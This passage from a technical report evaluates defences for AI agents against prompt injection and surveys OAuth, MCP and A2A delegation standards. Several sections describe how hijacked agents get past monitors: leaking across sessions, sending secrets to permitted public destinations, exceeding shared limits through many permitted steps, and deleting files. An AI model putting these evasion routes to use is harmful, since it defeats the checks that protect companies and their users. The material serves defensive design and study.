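Stealing data requires an agent to obtain it and then send it somewhere, so a rule against doing both in one session can block the second step. An agent can destroy or alter something with a single permitted action, which leaves no pair to forbid. For those attacks, the gateway relied mainly on comparing each action with a description of the task fixed at the start of the session. The comparison was coarse. In 12 of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got through, the agent created a false calendar event during a task that already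 allowed it to write. In four others, the agent was able to delete files because the list of forbidden pairs did not include reading and deleting.

An incomplete list can let many attacks through. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of the data-stealing attacks in InjecAgent succeeded. On another benchmark, the list included the pair that would have stopped them, but 60 of 200 covert attacks succeeded because the test's classifier had labelled two data-exporting tools as tools for writing.

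The checks also blocked legitimate work. Muruaga had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt users' tasks in 949 combinations of task and attack. Its completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. With the simulated approvals, the rate fell from 68.8% to 58.8% for banking tasks but didn't fall for travel tasks. A bank might accept that loss to prevent unauthorized transfers, but a company using an agent to organize calendars probably wouldn't.

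The zeros are impressive, but they come from known attacks and from rules that Muruaga wrote by hand for each benchmark. Muruaga also designed the additional, adaptive attacks. Progent, an earlier system that restricts tools with its own policy language, also reduced successful attacks to zero in a matched test, with about the same effect on useful work. The zeros therefore owe more to careful rules enforced outside the model than to this particular system. They are also weak evidence about narrowing between agents, which Muruaga tested separately in 99 scripted chains, where the software gave the expected answer every time.

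One adaptive attack succeeded because the gateway, by design, keeps no history between sessions. An agent read confidential data in one session and sent it outside in another.

### Destinations that outsiders can read

Even a complete set of rules can't stop every leak if the rules ignore what a message contains. In *DelegateGuard*, each handoff narrows the grant and reduces the number of further handoffs allowed, and cancelling a grant cancels everything derived from it. Before an agent sends anything, its monitor compares the sender, purpose, operation, data labels and destination with a grant that is still active, but it does not check the content or amount of what is sent.

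Under Proposition 1, any monitor of this kind will let an agent deliver secret content to a destination that the grant permits and outsiders can observe. The proof compares a harmless message that the monitor permits with a second message that has the same sender, purpose, operation, labels and destination, but contains a secret. Since the monitor uses only the details that the messages share, it must permit the second one too, and anybody watching the destination can read the secret.

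The proof assumes that the secret message has the same labels as the harmless one. This is realistic if the agent declares the labels itself, as the researchers allowed in one set of attacks, because a hijacked agent can leave one out. It is also realistic if one label covers both kinds of content. If all sales data has the label "sales", the monitor can't distinguish a regional total from a list of customers. But if trusted software attached separate labels to totals and names, and kept them attached as the data moved, the monitor could refuse names without reading the message. The proposition is correct for the monitor it describes, but good labels reduce how much can leak.

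In the experiments, agents carried out five kinds of office work, each with one legitimate destination. Four of the destinations were private, such as a reply to the user or an internal calendar. The fifth was a review comment in a code repository that outsiders could read, and the agent writing the comment had information about a security flaw the company had not yet announced. In 45 attacked runs with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, data leaked in 38 without the monitor and in nine with it. All nine leaks with the monitor came from the code-review task, which leaked in every one of its nine attacked runs.

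The researchers confirmed the cause by changing the destinations. In a larger set of attacks on three more tasks with visible destinations, 36 of 84 succeeded. When they treated every legitimate destination as private, none succeeded. A better model than Qwen2.5-7B, which is old and easily misled, would change only how often an agent tried to leak something, because the monitor would still permit the attempt.

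A simpler defence, a fixed list of permitted destinations, prevented leaks as well as the monitor did. In a test of 26 attacks by an adversary who mostly stayed within the agents' authority, both let through the same three, all in code review. The monitor did better when workers tried to continue after someone had cancelled the task, or to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. It blocked all ten such attempts, and the list blocked none. Narrowing grants is worth the trouble mainly for cases like these, and a company that only wants to keep data away from unknown websites could use a list.

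Ana's charting service is a visible destination in this sense, because the firm that runs it can read whatever arrives. The narrowed scope in the table keeps customers' names from the finance agent, so the agent can't send them on. That protection disappears if the agent has to read individual sales to add them up.

### Permitted actions that add up to a violation

A monitor that checks each action separately can also miss a violation that results only from several actions together. Forbidden pairs catch some of these cases, and Muruaga extends them to longer sequences, such as reading a confidential document, copying it into an ordinary file and then sending the file to a colleague. But a list of forbidden sequences can't express a limit on an amount. If three agents may each refund up to €500 and the department's limit is €1,000, it takes three refunds to exceed the limit, and whether they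 do depends on their amounts. In another EAIR experiment, agents together exceeded a shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted.

Information can accumulate in the same way. If Ana asks for the northern total up to Tuesday and then up to Wednesday, and only one customer bought anything on Wednesday, the difference between the two totals is the size of that sale, which she isn't allowed to see. Both requests are within her scope, and neither answer contains a forbidden record. Asking two different agents would make the pattern even harder to notice.

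### Content checks, declassification and running totals

*DelegateGuard* recommends adding a content check where a permitted destination is visible to outsiders. Checking every message worked badly in its tests. A filter that blocked any message containing the secret prevented every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages, because replying to the user often meant including confidential material. In tests of whole tasks, agents with this filter finished only 20% of their legitimate work. These tests were also easier than real use, because the filter looked for a marker that the researchers had planted. Real secrets have no marker, and agents paraphrase, as the exact search in EAIR showed.

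A content check is much easier if the message has a fixed form. The company could let the finance agent send the charting service only the four region names and four numbers, and have ordinary software reject anything else. A hijacked agent could still falsify the numbers or hide a little information in them, but it would not have room for a customer list, as it would if the service accepted free text.

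Some tasks also require a declassification rule, which states when information derived from restricted data may go to people who can't see the original. Strict label tracking would treat everything the finance agent writes after reading sales records as confidential, including the total Ana is entitled to. A rule could let ordinary code add up the sales and label the total "internal". It would have to set a minimum number of customers for each total, because a total for one customer reveals what that customer spent. The agent's model shouldn't apply the rule, for the same reason it shouldn't authorise its own calls.

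To limit amounts, the company needs a running total that covers every agent and, for many limits, every session. A token can't keep this total by itself. If a token with a caveat allowing refunds of up to €500 is copied to three agents, each copy keeps the caveat, but none records what the other agents have spent. *AESP* deducts payments from the parent's budget for this reason, and the same approach would work for refunds. For Ana's totals, the software would have to remember which questions she had already asked and refuse any whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a single sale. This is considerably harder than adding up money, because she could combine many answers or compare hers with a colleague's.

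Keeping a total also removes part of the advantage of macaroons, which holders can narrow without contacting anyone. Veski and colleagues measured narrowing a macaroon this way as 30 times faster than asking a central server for a narrower token at each handoff. But an agent that must check a shared limit has to contact whoever keeps the total before it acts. When the agents belong to different companies, they also have to agree on who keeps the total.

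## What existing standards record about delegation

Companies whose agents work together have to read a grant in the same way before they can share a limit or check each other's permissions. The record behind an explicit delegation, of who may do what, for whom and until when, may be enough for a company's own database, but a charting service that has never dealt with Ana's employer needs to know more. A complete record would answer nine questions:

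1. Who granted the authority?
2. Who is acting?
3. For whom?
4. Which actions does the grant cover, on which resources?
5. What other limits apply, such as an amount, a purpose or a list of permitted recipients?
6. When does the authority end?
7. May the agent pass it on, and how far?
8. How can somebody revoke it early?
9. How can a stranger, meaning a service with no earlier connection to the grantor, verify all this?

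The person an agent acts for is often also the one who grants its authority. In Ana's case, the chart is for her, but the company grants access to the sales records. If a delegation record named only Ana, a reader could conclude that she may read individual sales.

Some standards cover only one company or one call, so it would be unfair to expect every standard to address all nine questions. But engineers have to supply their own answers to any questions their standard doesn't address.

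### Earlier delegation formats

Computer scientists answered most of these questions long before anyone built agents from language models. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) presents a logic based on the relation "speaks for". If a program speaks for Ana, a system may treat the program's statements as hers. The logic represents delegation as "B for A", which requires that A has delegated to B and B has accepted. An access list can therefore give "the finance agent for Ana" different rights from either of them alone. The logic also covers an agent that merely quotes someone, as when the assistant claims without proof that a request came from Ana.

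SPKI, a certificate format from the late 1990s, turned similar ideas into a data structure. In *SPKI Certificate Theory* (1999), Ellison, Frantz and colleagues reduce each authorisation certificate to five fields: the issuer *I*, the subject *S* who receives the authority, a yes-or-no value *D* for whether the subject may delegate further, the authorisation *A* and the validity *V*. If the subject of one certificate issued the next, and the first permits delegation, a computer can combine the two:

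(*I*₁, *S*₁, yes, *A*₁, *V*₁) + (*S*₁, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₂, *V*₂) = (*I*₁, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂)

The intersections mean authority can only narrow along the chain, as in Muruaga's rule for joining scopes. SPKI had an online check for whether a certificate was still valid, but no separate field for the person an agent was acting for. Every chain had to start from an entry in the service's own access list, so a complete stranger couldn't use SPKI.

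For years, scientists used a third format, the proxy certificate. A physicist whose job ran overnight on several universities' computers could sign a temporary certificate that let the job fetch data in the physicist's name. Tuecke, Welch and colleagues standardised these certificates in 2004, with a limit on further handoffs and a field for a policy restricting the job's rights. Most users still passed on all or nearly all of their rights.

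None of these formats became widely used, mainly because few services needed them. On the early web, a person usually logged in to one site, which kept its own list of what that person could do. Adopting a delegation format meant changing the software at both ends for little immediate benefit. Ordinary security software rejected proxy certificates by default, because under the usual rules an individual's certificate can't sign another one. SPKI left each application to define its own permissions, so two organisations that adopted it would still have had to agree on what "read" covered.

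Jones and colleagues describe WS-Trust, an XML-based way to exchange security tokens between web services, as a forerunner of their own standard. They note that developers had since moved to JSON and simpler web interfaces.

### OAuth Token Exchange

OAuth Token Exchange, the successor to WS-Trust, comes closest to a delegation record among the published OAuth standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released it in January 2020 as RFC 8693. Its delegation fields go into a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named values that is usually signed.

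Suppose the assistant has called the finance agent with a token for Ana, and the finance agent needs another token for the sales database:

1. The finance agent sends Ana's token to the company's authorisation server as the "subject token", which identifies the party the request is for.
2. It adds an "actor token" to identify itself, and specifies the database and the scope it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and applies the company's policy.
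4. If the policy allows the request, the server issues a new token for the database.

The actor token is optional. Without it, the agent can only impersonate Ana, because the server has no evidence of a separate actor to record. Even with an actor token, the server can leave the agent out of the new token. The standard also lets a company skip authenticating the program that makes the request, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

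If the server records everyone, the contents of the finance agent's new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "sales-database",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "totals.read",
  "exp": 1796637900,
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. Ana is the subject. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, the finance agent, and the nested "act" field identifies the assistant, which acted earlier. The long number is an expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 10:05 UTC on December 7, 2026.

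With this token the database can apply Ana's limits, which it couldn't do in her original chain. But the token still omits a lot of information.

Under RFC 8693, the assistant's entry is for information only. A service that receives the token must base its access decision on the top-level fields and the current actor, not on earlier actors. Suppose the company discovers that an attacker controls the assistant. A database that refused every token listing the assistant as an earlier actor would break the rule. The authorisation server could have refused the exchange earlier, when the finance agent presented a token in which the assistant was still the current actor. After one more exchange, the assistant is an earlier actor for the server too. The rule probably means that services don't need policies for chains of any length, but it also prevents a check that would be useful against a compromised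 agent in the middle of a chain.

The token also doesn't record who decided to grant the authority. The server signed the token, but Ana may have approved the request, an administrator may have written a policy that allows it, or the server may allow all such requests.

The database's developers decide what the scope "totals.read" means. It doesn't restrict the finance agent to the third quarter or specify who may receive the totals. RFC 8693 suggests limiting scopes to prevent abuse but doesn't require a new token to have a narrower scope than the old one.

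A field called "may_act" partly covers passing authority on. Ana's original token could list the finance agent there, and the server could then refuse an exchange by any other agent. But "may_act" and "act" can contain only details that identify a party. An expiry date inside either has no meaning, so a company can't use these fields to let the finance agent act until five o'clock and the charting service only until noon.

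The exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so revocation depends on the company's own software. If the company cancels Ana's original token at 10:01, the database token can keep working until 10:05 unless that software cancels it too.

RFC 8693 also leaves the trust model to implementers. The charting firm could check a token's signature if it had the right key, but it would need another way to find out whether to trust Ana's company and what "totals.read" covers.

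### More precise permissions and harder-to-steal tokens

Scopes become even less precise when one token covers several services. Suppose the finance agent requests the scopes "read" and "send" for the database and the charting service. Under RFC 8693, it is requesting both scopes on both services, including permission to send to the database and read from the charting service, neither of which it needs.

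Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, let an application describe what it wants in a structured object instead:

```
{
  "type": "sales_report",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["regional_totals"],
  "quarter": "2026-Q3"
}
```

The standard defines the first three field names, and Ana's company would define "quarter" and all the values. A bank could add an amount and a payee in the same way. RAR can therefore express almost any limit, but a service has to know the type to interpret the object. The charting firm wouldn't know what a "sales_report" permits unless Ana's company explained it.

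Software support for RAR is also incomplete. Duende, which sells authorisation server software, was still considering whether to add RAR in August 2026, three years after RAR was published. DeCock (2026), who works for Duende, advised developers in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* to start learning RAR because newer proposals depend on it.

Sender-bound tokens address token theft. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token, and the agent proves with each request that it holds the matching private key. The IETF has published two ways to do this. RFC 8705 (2020) uses certificates, and RFC 9449 (2023), known as DPoP, uses a signed proof attached to each request. Both identify the acting agent much more reliably, but neither adds information about whom the action is for or what its limits are. Bearer tokens remain the most common kind.

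### Transaction tokens

Several newer OAuth standards were still going through the IETF's approval process in late 2026. A working group agrees on a draft, a steering group called the IESG approves it, and an editor then prepares it for publication as an RFC.

| Standard | Status |
|---|---|
| Token Exchange | Published in 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published in 2023 |
| Sender-bound tokens | Published in 2020 (certificates) and 2023 (DPoP) |
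| Identity chaining | Approved by the IESG; in the RFC Editor's queue in August 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Agreed by the working group; due to go to the IESG in December 2026 |
| Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG) | Working group draft; version 04 dates from May 2026 |

Transaction tokens carry the details of a request through one company's systems. In an example from *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares. The program that receives the order gets a token from a separate service. The token records the customer, the action, the stock, the quantity and a transaction number. Each internal service that handles the order receives this token and must pass it on unmodified. A compromised service can't change 100 to 1,000 in the token without invalidating the signature. It could still send the next service a request for 1,000 shares,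 so that service has to compare the request with the token, and the draft leaves companies to decide how.

This suits Ana's chain inside her company. The token could contain her identity, the third quarter and her restriction to totals, and these details would reach the finance agent however the assistant worded its message. Ma and colleagues repaired their simulated workplace in much the same way.

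Transaction tokens fit less well when an agent decides what to do as it goes. They last minutes at most, whereas an agent may work for hours, and their details are fixed before the agent has read anything. The token service can issue a replacement that narrows the permitted actions or adds details, but not one that allows more. The replacement must preserve the list of programs that requested the earlier tokens. Tulshibagwale and colleagues don't define how to store that list, and an ordinary transaction token identifies only the program that requested it. Ana's token might therefore reach the database with no record of the finance agent.

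Programs inside the company can also start a transaction, for example on a schedule, and may name the user in an unsigned statement. The token service has to authenticate the program and decide whether to accept the user it names. If a company gave an agent too much freedom to choose the user, an attacker who hijacked the agent could name a sales director instead of Ana and receive a valid token in the director's name.

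A transaction token is valid only within one "trust domain", a group of systems under common security controls. The charting service belongs to another company, so it must reject the token.

### Identity chaining between companies

For calls to another company, Tulshibagwale and colleagues refer developers to identity chaining. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine Token Exchange with an older OAuth standard for presenting a signed grant. For Ana's chart, the steps would be:

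1. The finance agent gives its token to its own company's authorisation server and requests a grant for the charting firm.
2. The server issues a short-lived signed grant addressed to the charting firm's authorisation server.
3. The finance agent presents the grant there.
4. The charting firm's server checks the signature, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
5. The finance agent uses this token to call the charting service.

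Either server can add, remove or change fields along the way, and Schwenkschuster and colleagues don't define a format for the information that gets through. The second company may therefore not know who originally authorised the request or what they were allowed to do, although DeCock optimistically says it does.

There are good reasons for this freedom. Ana may have a different account name at the other company, or none. In one example in the draft, a bank removes a customer's account type before contacting a payment service, which needs only the transaction limit. The charting firm likewise has no obvious need for Ana's name. But a server may also drop the list of earlier actors, which the draft treats as optional.

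If the charting firm then calls a mapping company, they repeat the process. The charting firm's server writes the new grant and determines what it includes. The mapping company can verify that the charting firm vouched for the request, but it cannot check what Ana's employer originally granted. Each company has to trust the previous company's account of all the earlier steps, and the two must have exchanged keys in advance. This works for regular business partners, but not for an agent that finds a new supplier online and has to place an order a minute later.

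Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the second company against issuing refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without starting over. The finance agent could use a refresh token to keep its access to the charting service after Ana had logged out or lost her permission. Without one, its access ends soon after the current access token expires. In the draft's example, an access token lasts 60 seconds.

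Companies that need to cut off access sooner can use CAEP, an OpenID standard for notifying other services of security events as they happen. According to DeCock, these events include a cancelled session, a changed credential and a device that no longer meets security rules. Such events are broader than a single delegation, so a company could use CAEP to report that Ana's session had ended but would need something more specific to report that she had withdrawn only her request for a chart.

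### The Identity Assertion grant

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines a more specific version of identity chaining, called ID-JAG. Many companies have an identity provider, a service that lets employees log in once and use many applications. ID-JAG extends the provider's role to access between those applications. The assistant gives the identity provider proof of Ana's login and requests a grant for, say, the company's chat service. The chat service already trusts the identity provider for logins, so it can accept the grant and issue a token without asking Ana for approval. It can still refuse or narrow the request under its own policy.

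An ID-JAG grant must include the information needed for several of the nine questions: the identity provider, the user, the receiving server, the application that will act, and an expiry time. It may also include scopes or a RAR object. Ana's employer can then decide in one place which applications may exchange data. Previously, each pair of applications might have connected without the identity provider detecting it.

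The grant contains much less information about agents. It must identify the application, but one application may run many agents, and Parecki and colleagues state that an application's identity is no substitute for an actor's. The "act" field is optional. An application can send an actor token with its request, but the draft has no rules for checking the token or deciding whether the agent should then appear in the grant. Parecki and colleagues warn that with the wrong rules, an application could combine Ana's valid token with an unrelated agent's token and obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority. They leave the problem to future extensions.

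A server that receives an ID-JAG must not use it to obtain access anywhere else, so the second hop needs a new grant from an identity provider that the next service trusts, or some other mechanism. This restriction prevents a service from collecting grants and using them elsewhere, but it also means that no single ID-JAG covers Ana's whole chain. If the charting firm has never connected to her employer's identity provider, ID-JAG doesn't work for that call.

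McGuinness, who co-wrote the draft, considers its treatment of actors inadequate. In the blog post *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, McGuinness argues that services still learn about delegation from context, from conventions about the "sub" field, or by guessing from the application's identifier. All of these are implicit delegation, even though the service holds a signed token. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) is one of several individual proposals to fix this.

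### What MCP requires

MCP builds on OAuth, so what it records about delegation depends heavily on the tokens a company chooses. Authorisation is optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of July 28, 2026. Servers that support it over the web should follow the specification, but local servers, which exchange data directly with the host program on the same machine, should not. Under earlier revisions, local servers were meant to take credentials from their environment instead, which in practice usually means a key that someone has stored there.

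The specification covers requests from an MCP client to an MCP server on behalf of a "resource owner", OAuth's term for whoever can grant access to the data. In Ana's case, this is her assistant's call to the server in front of the sales database. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) points out that real deployments are rarely this simple and can involve several services and organisations.

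MCP restricts the second hop, where a server calls another service. The June 2025 revision forbade the server to forward its client's token to that service and required it to use a separate token. The same revision required each token to be meant for the server that receives it, and the July 2026 revision kept this requirement, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*.

This stops a malicious server from reusing Ana's token elsewhere. But the server in front of the sales database still needs a second token. It could use Token Exchange to get one that identifies Ana, or it could open the database with a service account that can read everything. The rule against forwarding allows both. In the second case, the record at the second hop no longer identifies Ana, and the server becomes a potential confused deputy with a valid credential.

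The other authorisation changes in July 2026 mostly concerned identifying software. The *Playbook* reports that MCP's preferred method is now for applications to publish a document describing themselves, instead of registering automatically with each server, and that responses now identify the authorisation server that sent them. These changes help the parties confirm whom they are dealing with, but do not record on whose behalf a later call is made.

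Enterprise-Managed Authorization, added in June 2026, matters more for companies. Raj's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* describes how it uses ID-JAG to let a company's identity provider grant access to every approved MCP server. An employer that adopted it would have a central record of which applications may act for Ana on which servers. As with ID-JAG itself, handling actors is optional, and the next hop needs a new grant.

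### What A2A requires

A2A is meant for calls between agents, but its security rules mostly concern the immediate caller. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that version 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation. An agent that asks for a list of tasks receives only those it is allowed to see. If it asks about a particular task, the server must check its access before doing anything that might reveal whether the task exists.

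These checks protect one caller's tasks from other callers. They would stop a stranger's agent from reading Ana's chart while the finance agent was working on it. They don't establish whether the assistant may request the chart for Ana, because the caller they check is the assistant. Similarly, the "permission denied" error in A2A's library for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, means that the caller lacks permission for the operation.

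An Agent Card can ask for credentials such as OAuth tokens. The official A2A specification from May 2025 left how the caller obtains them outside the protocol and required only that servers authenticate each request. If the assistant presents a token with Ana as its subject, the finance agent can identify whom the request is for, but the protocol also works with an API key, which gives the finance agent no information about her.

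When the finance agent calls the charting service, it sends a new A2A request with a new credential. The request identifies the finance agent as the caller and contains information about Ana only if the finance agent, or the software around it, adds it.

A2A has places for this information. Every task has a metadata field for custom data, and developers can define extensions to the protocol. An Agent Card can mark an extension as required, and the agent can then reject callers that don't declare support for it. Ana's company could write a delegation extension with all nine answers and make its finance agent require it. This would be sensible within the company, but the charting firm would have to adopt the same extension. A caller could also declare support for the extension and still send false information.

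### The standards compared

A company connecting its own agents could use these standards to answer most of the nine questions if it made the optional fields mandatory and set its own vocabulary. Token Exchange can record Ana and the finance agent, a transaction token can fix the details of her request, and a RAR object can state limits that a scope can't. The answers are much less reliable between companies, where servers may rewrite or remove information. None of the standards lets a complete stranger verify the original grant.

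The table shows what each standard provides by itself. RAR can add detailed actions and limits to many of these tokens, and sender binding can strengthen the evidence of who is acting.

| Question | Token Exchange | Transaction tokens | Identity chaining | ID-JAG | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted it? | Issuing server only | Issuing server, optional | Issuing server only | Identity provider | Depends on the token | Depends on the credential |
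| Who is acting? | Optional | Program that requested the token | Optional | Application; agent optional | Client | Calling agent |
| For whom? | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly under another name | Yes | Depends on the token | Depends on the credential |
| Which actions and resources? | Optional scope | Required scope | Optional; no set format | Optional scope or RAR | Depends on the token | Depends on the credential |
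| What other limits? | None defined | Optional details of the request | No set format | Optional, through RAR | None defined | None defined |
| Until when? | Recommended | Required | Required | Required | Depends on the token | Depends on the credential |
| May the agent pass it on? | Can name the permitted next actor | Unmodified, within one trust domain | New grant at each boundary | New grant for each receiving server | Separate token for the next service | Left to the agents |
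| How can someone revoke it? | Left to implementers | Mainly by short expiry | Mainly by short expiry | Left to implementers | Left to implementers | Can cancel a task, not a grant |
| Can a stranger verify it? | Trust left to implementers | No | Only if the servers already trust each other | Only if it trusts the same identity provider | No common method | Can verify a signed Agent Card, not a grant |

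## Whether a new delegation format is needed

By October 2026, Amazon had blocked Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent, from buying anything on its site. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta replied that the details go into secure storage that the model never reads. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports that United Airlines said in November it would block unauthorised agents too, while Delta lets agents book through a customer's account and holds the customer responsible.

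A company in this position can see a valid login but not what the customer told the agent to do. Supporters of a common delegation format want the agent to carry a record of those instructions that any shop or airline could check. Amazon could still refuse Muse, since a shop may have commercial reasons to keep agents out, but a shop that wants agents' business would have a better basis for accepting it.

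### The argument for a common format

Stated step by step, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents increasingly act for people and companies in systems that somebody else runs.
2. To decide what such an agent may do, the system's owner has to know who granted its authority, for whom and within what limits.
3. Existing standards don't deliver this information reliably once a request has crossed several company boundaries.
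4. Companies can't fill the gap with private arrangements, because they would need too many.
5. So independent systems need one agreed format for the information.

The disputes with Amazon and United support the first premise, but they don't show how much of agents' work crosses company boundaries. A coding agent that works only inside its owner's network doesn't need a format that outsiders can read.

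The second premise is too strong. A café that sells coffee to an agent mostly needs to know that the payment is good. Delta manages without a record of the customer's instructions because it has somebody to hold responsible. Holding somebody responsible works less well when the harm falls on other people and a refund would not undo it, as would happen if customers' names leaked through Ana's chart.

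The existing OAuth standards support the third premise, since under them each company's server may rewrite or drop what the previous one sent. Reece (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* and attributes the problem to the fact that these mechanisms were designed for a single trust domain and a small number of handoffs.

The fourth premise rests partly on arithmetic. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* companies, so 100 companies could need 4,950 private arrangements, whereas with a common format each company builds one implementation. But a common format removes only the work of translating between formats. A charting firm that can read Ana's grant still has to decide whether to trust her employer's signature.

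The argument for a new delegation format is strong for delegation chains that cross several companies with no shared contract, but fairly weak for a company connecting its own agents.

### What the new proposals would add

Most of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the IETF. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months unless revised. If a working group adopts a draft, the group becomes responsible for the text, and the file name then normally begins with "draft-ietf". Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that a proposal isn't an accepted standard just because the OAuth group has discussed it. Vendors' announcements often leave the difference between a proposal and a standard unclear.

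The proposal closest to a full record of delegation comes from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*. The nested "act" field in RFC 8693 can list the agents in a chain, but it omits the limits that applied at each handoff, and the authorisation server writes it without any proof from the agents. Liu and colleagues keep "act" and add a second field, "delegation_chain", with one record for each handoff. In Ana's case, the record of the assistant's handoff to the finance agent might look like this:

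```
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "delegator_id": "spiffe://company.example/assistant",
    "delegatee_id": "spiffe://company.example/finance-agent",
    "delegation_timestamp": 1796637600,
    "scope": "totals.read",
    "operation_summary": "Chart third-quarter sales by region",
    "root_evidence_ref": "ana-request-4417",
    "delegator_signature": "...",
    "as_signature": "..."
  }
]
```

The "root_evidence_ref" field points to the company's separate record of Ana's original approval. The draft requires the server to sign every record and recommends that the assistant sign too. With both signatures, an attacker who took over the server could not invent a handoff, and the assistant's owner could not later deny one. The assistant's signature would not help against an attacker who had hijacked the assistant.

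Each handoff must keep or narrow the permissions of the one before. This is easy to check for a list of scopes, since every item on the new list must appear on the old one. But the draft also allows a "delegated policy", which can be a small program. The draft's example permits only an inventory check on item 123. Proving that one program never allows anything another forbids can be very hard, and Liu and colleagues leave the method to whoever builds the system. They also cover only straight chains, so a job that splits among three agents and comes back together would need a later extension.

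*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who took part in a delegation. It defines six profiles, or sets of rules for using an existing standard, each combining two choices. A company first chooses what evidence it wants. In a "declared" chain, recipients trust the server's account of who took part. In a "verified" chain, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running cryptographic summary that ties each step to the earlier ones. The company then chooses whether recipients see the whole chain, a selection from it, or only the agent now acting.

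A service with access to the whole chain could refuse a request because of a compromised agent earlier in it, which RFC 8693 alone doesn't permit. Prasad and colleagues deliberately leave out what each agent may do and don't try to judge whether a request's content is safe. A company could in principle use their rules for the chain and Liu and colleagues' records for the limits, but the two designs record the same handoffs differently, and nobody has yet reconciled them.

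McGuinness's more modest actor profile would make the "act" field work the same way in the grants that cross between companies and in the access tokens that services receive. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an academic paper by South, Marro and colleagues, goes further. It proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with one credential that describes the agent and another in which the user authorises that agent within stated limits. This design shows who granted the authority, which an ordinary OAuth token often leaves unclear.

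There are many more proposals. The July 2026 agenda of WIMSE, the IETF group that works on identities for running software, included proposals for "per-hop delegation above workload credentials" and a "Mandate JWT". Another draft is titled WIMSE Agent Delegation Chain. In April of that year, a W3C community group watched a demonstration of MCPI, which adds agent identity and delegation to MCP. If each of these gained a few users, companies would again need translators between them.

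| Proposal | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "delegation_chain" field | Limits and signatures for each handoff | Individual draft; the June version expires on December 8, 2026 |
| Actor-chain profiles | Rules for extending a chain and choosing who sees it | Individual draft; the June version expires on December 17, 2026 |
| Actor profile | Consistent use of the "act" field | Individual draft |
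| Agent credentials | A credential for the agent and one for the user's authorisation | Academic paper from 2025 |

### Combining what already exists

Kasselman and colleagues think engineers can do most of this without a new format. Their draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), was on the same WIMSE agenda in July. It treats an agent like any other running software, with an identity from WIMSE's mechanisms and permissions from OAuth. Transaction tokens can then carry a request's details within a company, and identity chaining can take the request to the next company.

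Products built this way are already appearing. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway that obtains an ID-JAG grant from a company's identity provider. The grant identifies both the person and the agent, so the company can give the agent less access than the person has. The gateway then checks each tool call with a separate policy engine before forwarding it. Traefik reports testing the whole exchange with authorisation systems from two suppliers, Okta and Janssen. These are a vendor's own tests, but they involve working software, which most of the new formats lack.

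This would cover Ana's request as far as the finance agent, but not a charting firm that has no connection to her employer's identity provider, or anyone that firm calls.

Some supporters of the existing standards would argue that nobody has to verify a whole delegation chain if each company answers for the one it hired. A restaurant, for example, holds its supplier responsible for the vegetables without inspecting the supplier's contract with the farm. This is a sensible way to run most commerce, and probably most agents too. It fails when a company at the far end of the chain needs to refuse a request in time rather than sue afterwards, or when the companies have no contract to sue under.

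The distinction between using existing formats and creating a new one is also somewhat blurred. WIMSE was still working through comments on its basic credentials in July 2026, and transaction tokens and ID-JAG are drafts too. A profile that makes optional fields compulsory and fixes their meaning is itself a new agreement between companies. McGuinness's draft could reasonably count as either a use of existing formats or a new one.

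Neither a new format nor a careful combination of old ones can help where a connection can't carry the delegation record. In reply to a proposal for IETF work on agents' audit records, Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked how a delegation chain should continue through a hop that uses a cookie, an API key or a company's own session token. Such a hop has no OAuth token to hold a new field. If Ana's finance agent reaches an old database with a static key, the record stops there until the company fixes that connection.

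### Agreeing what a permission means

Two companies can agree on where to write a permission and still disagree about what it permits. The inventory example in Liu and colleagues' draft is precise for a server that knows what an "inventory check" covers, but another company might include the purchase price or the supplier's name in that check. SPKI had this problem in the 1990s, and Rich Authorization Requests still have it.

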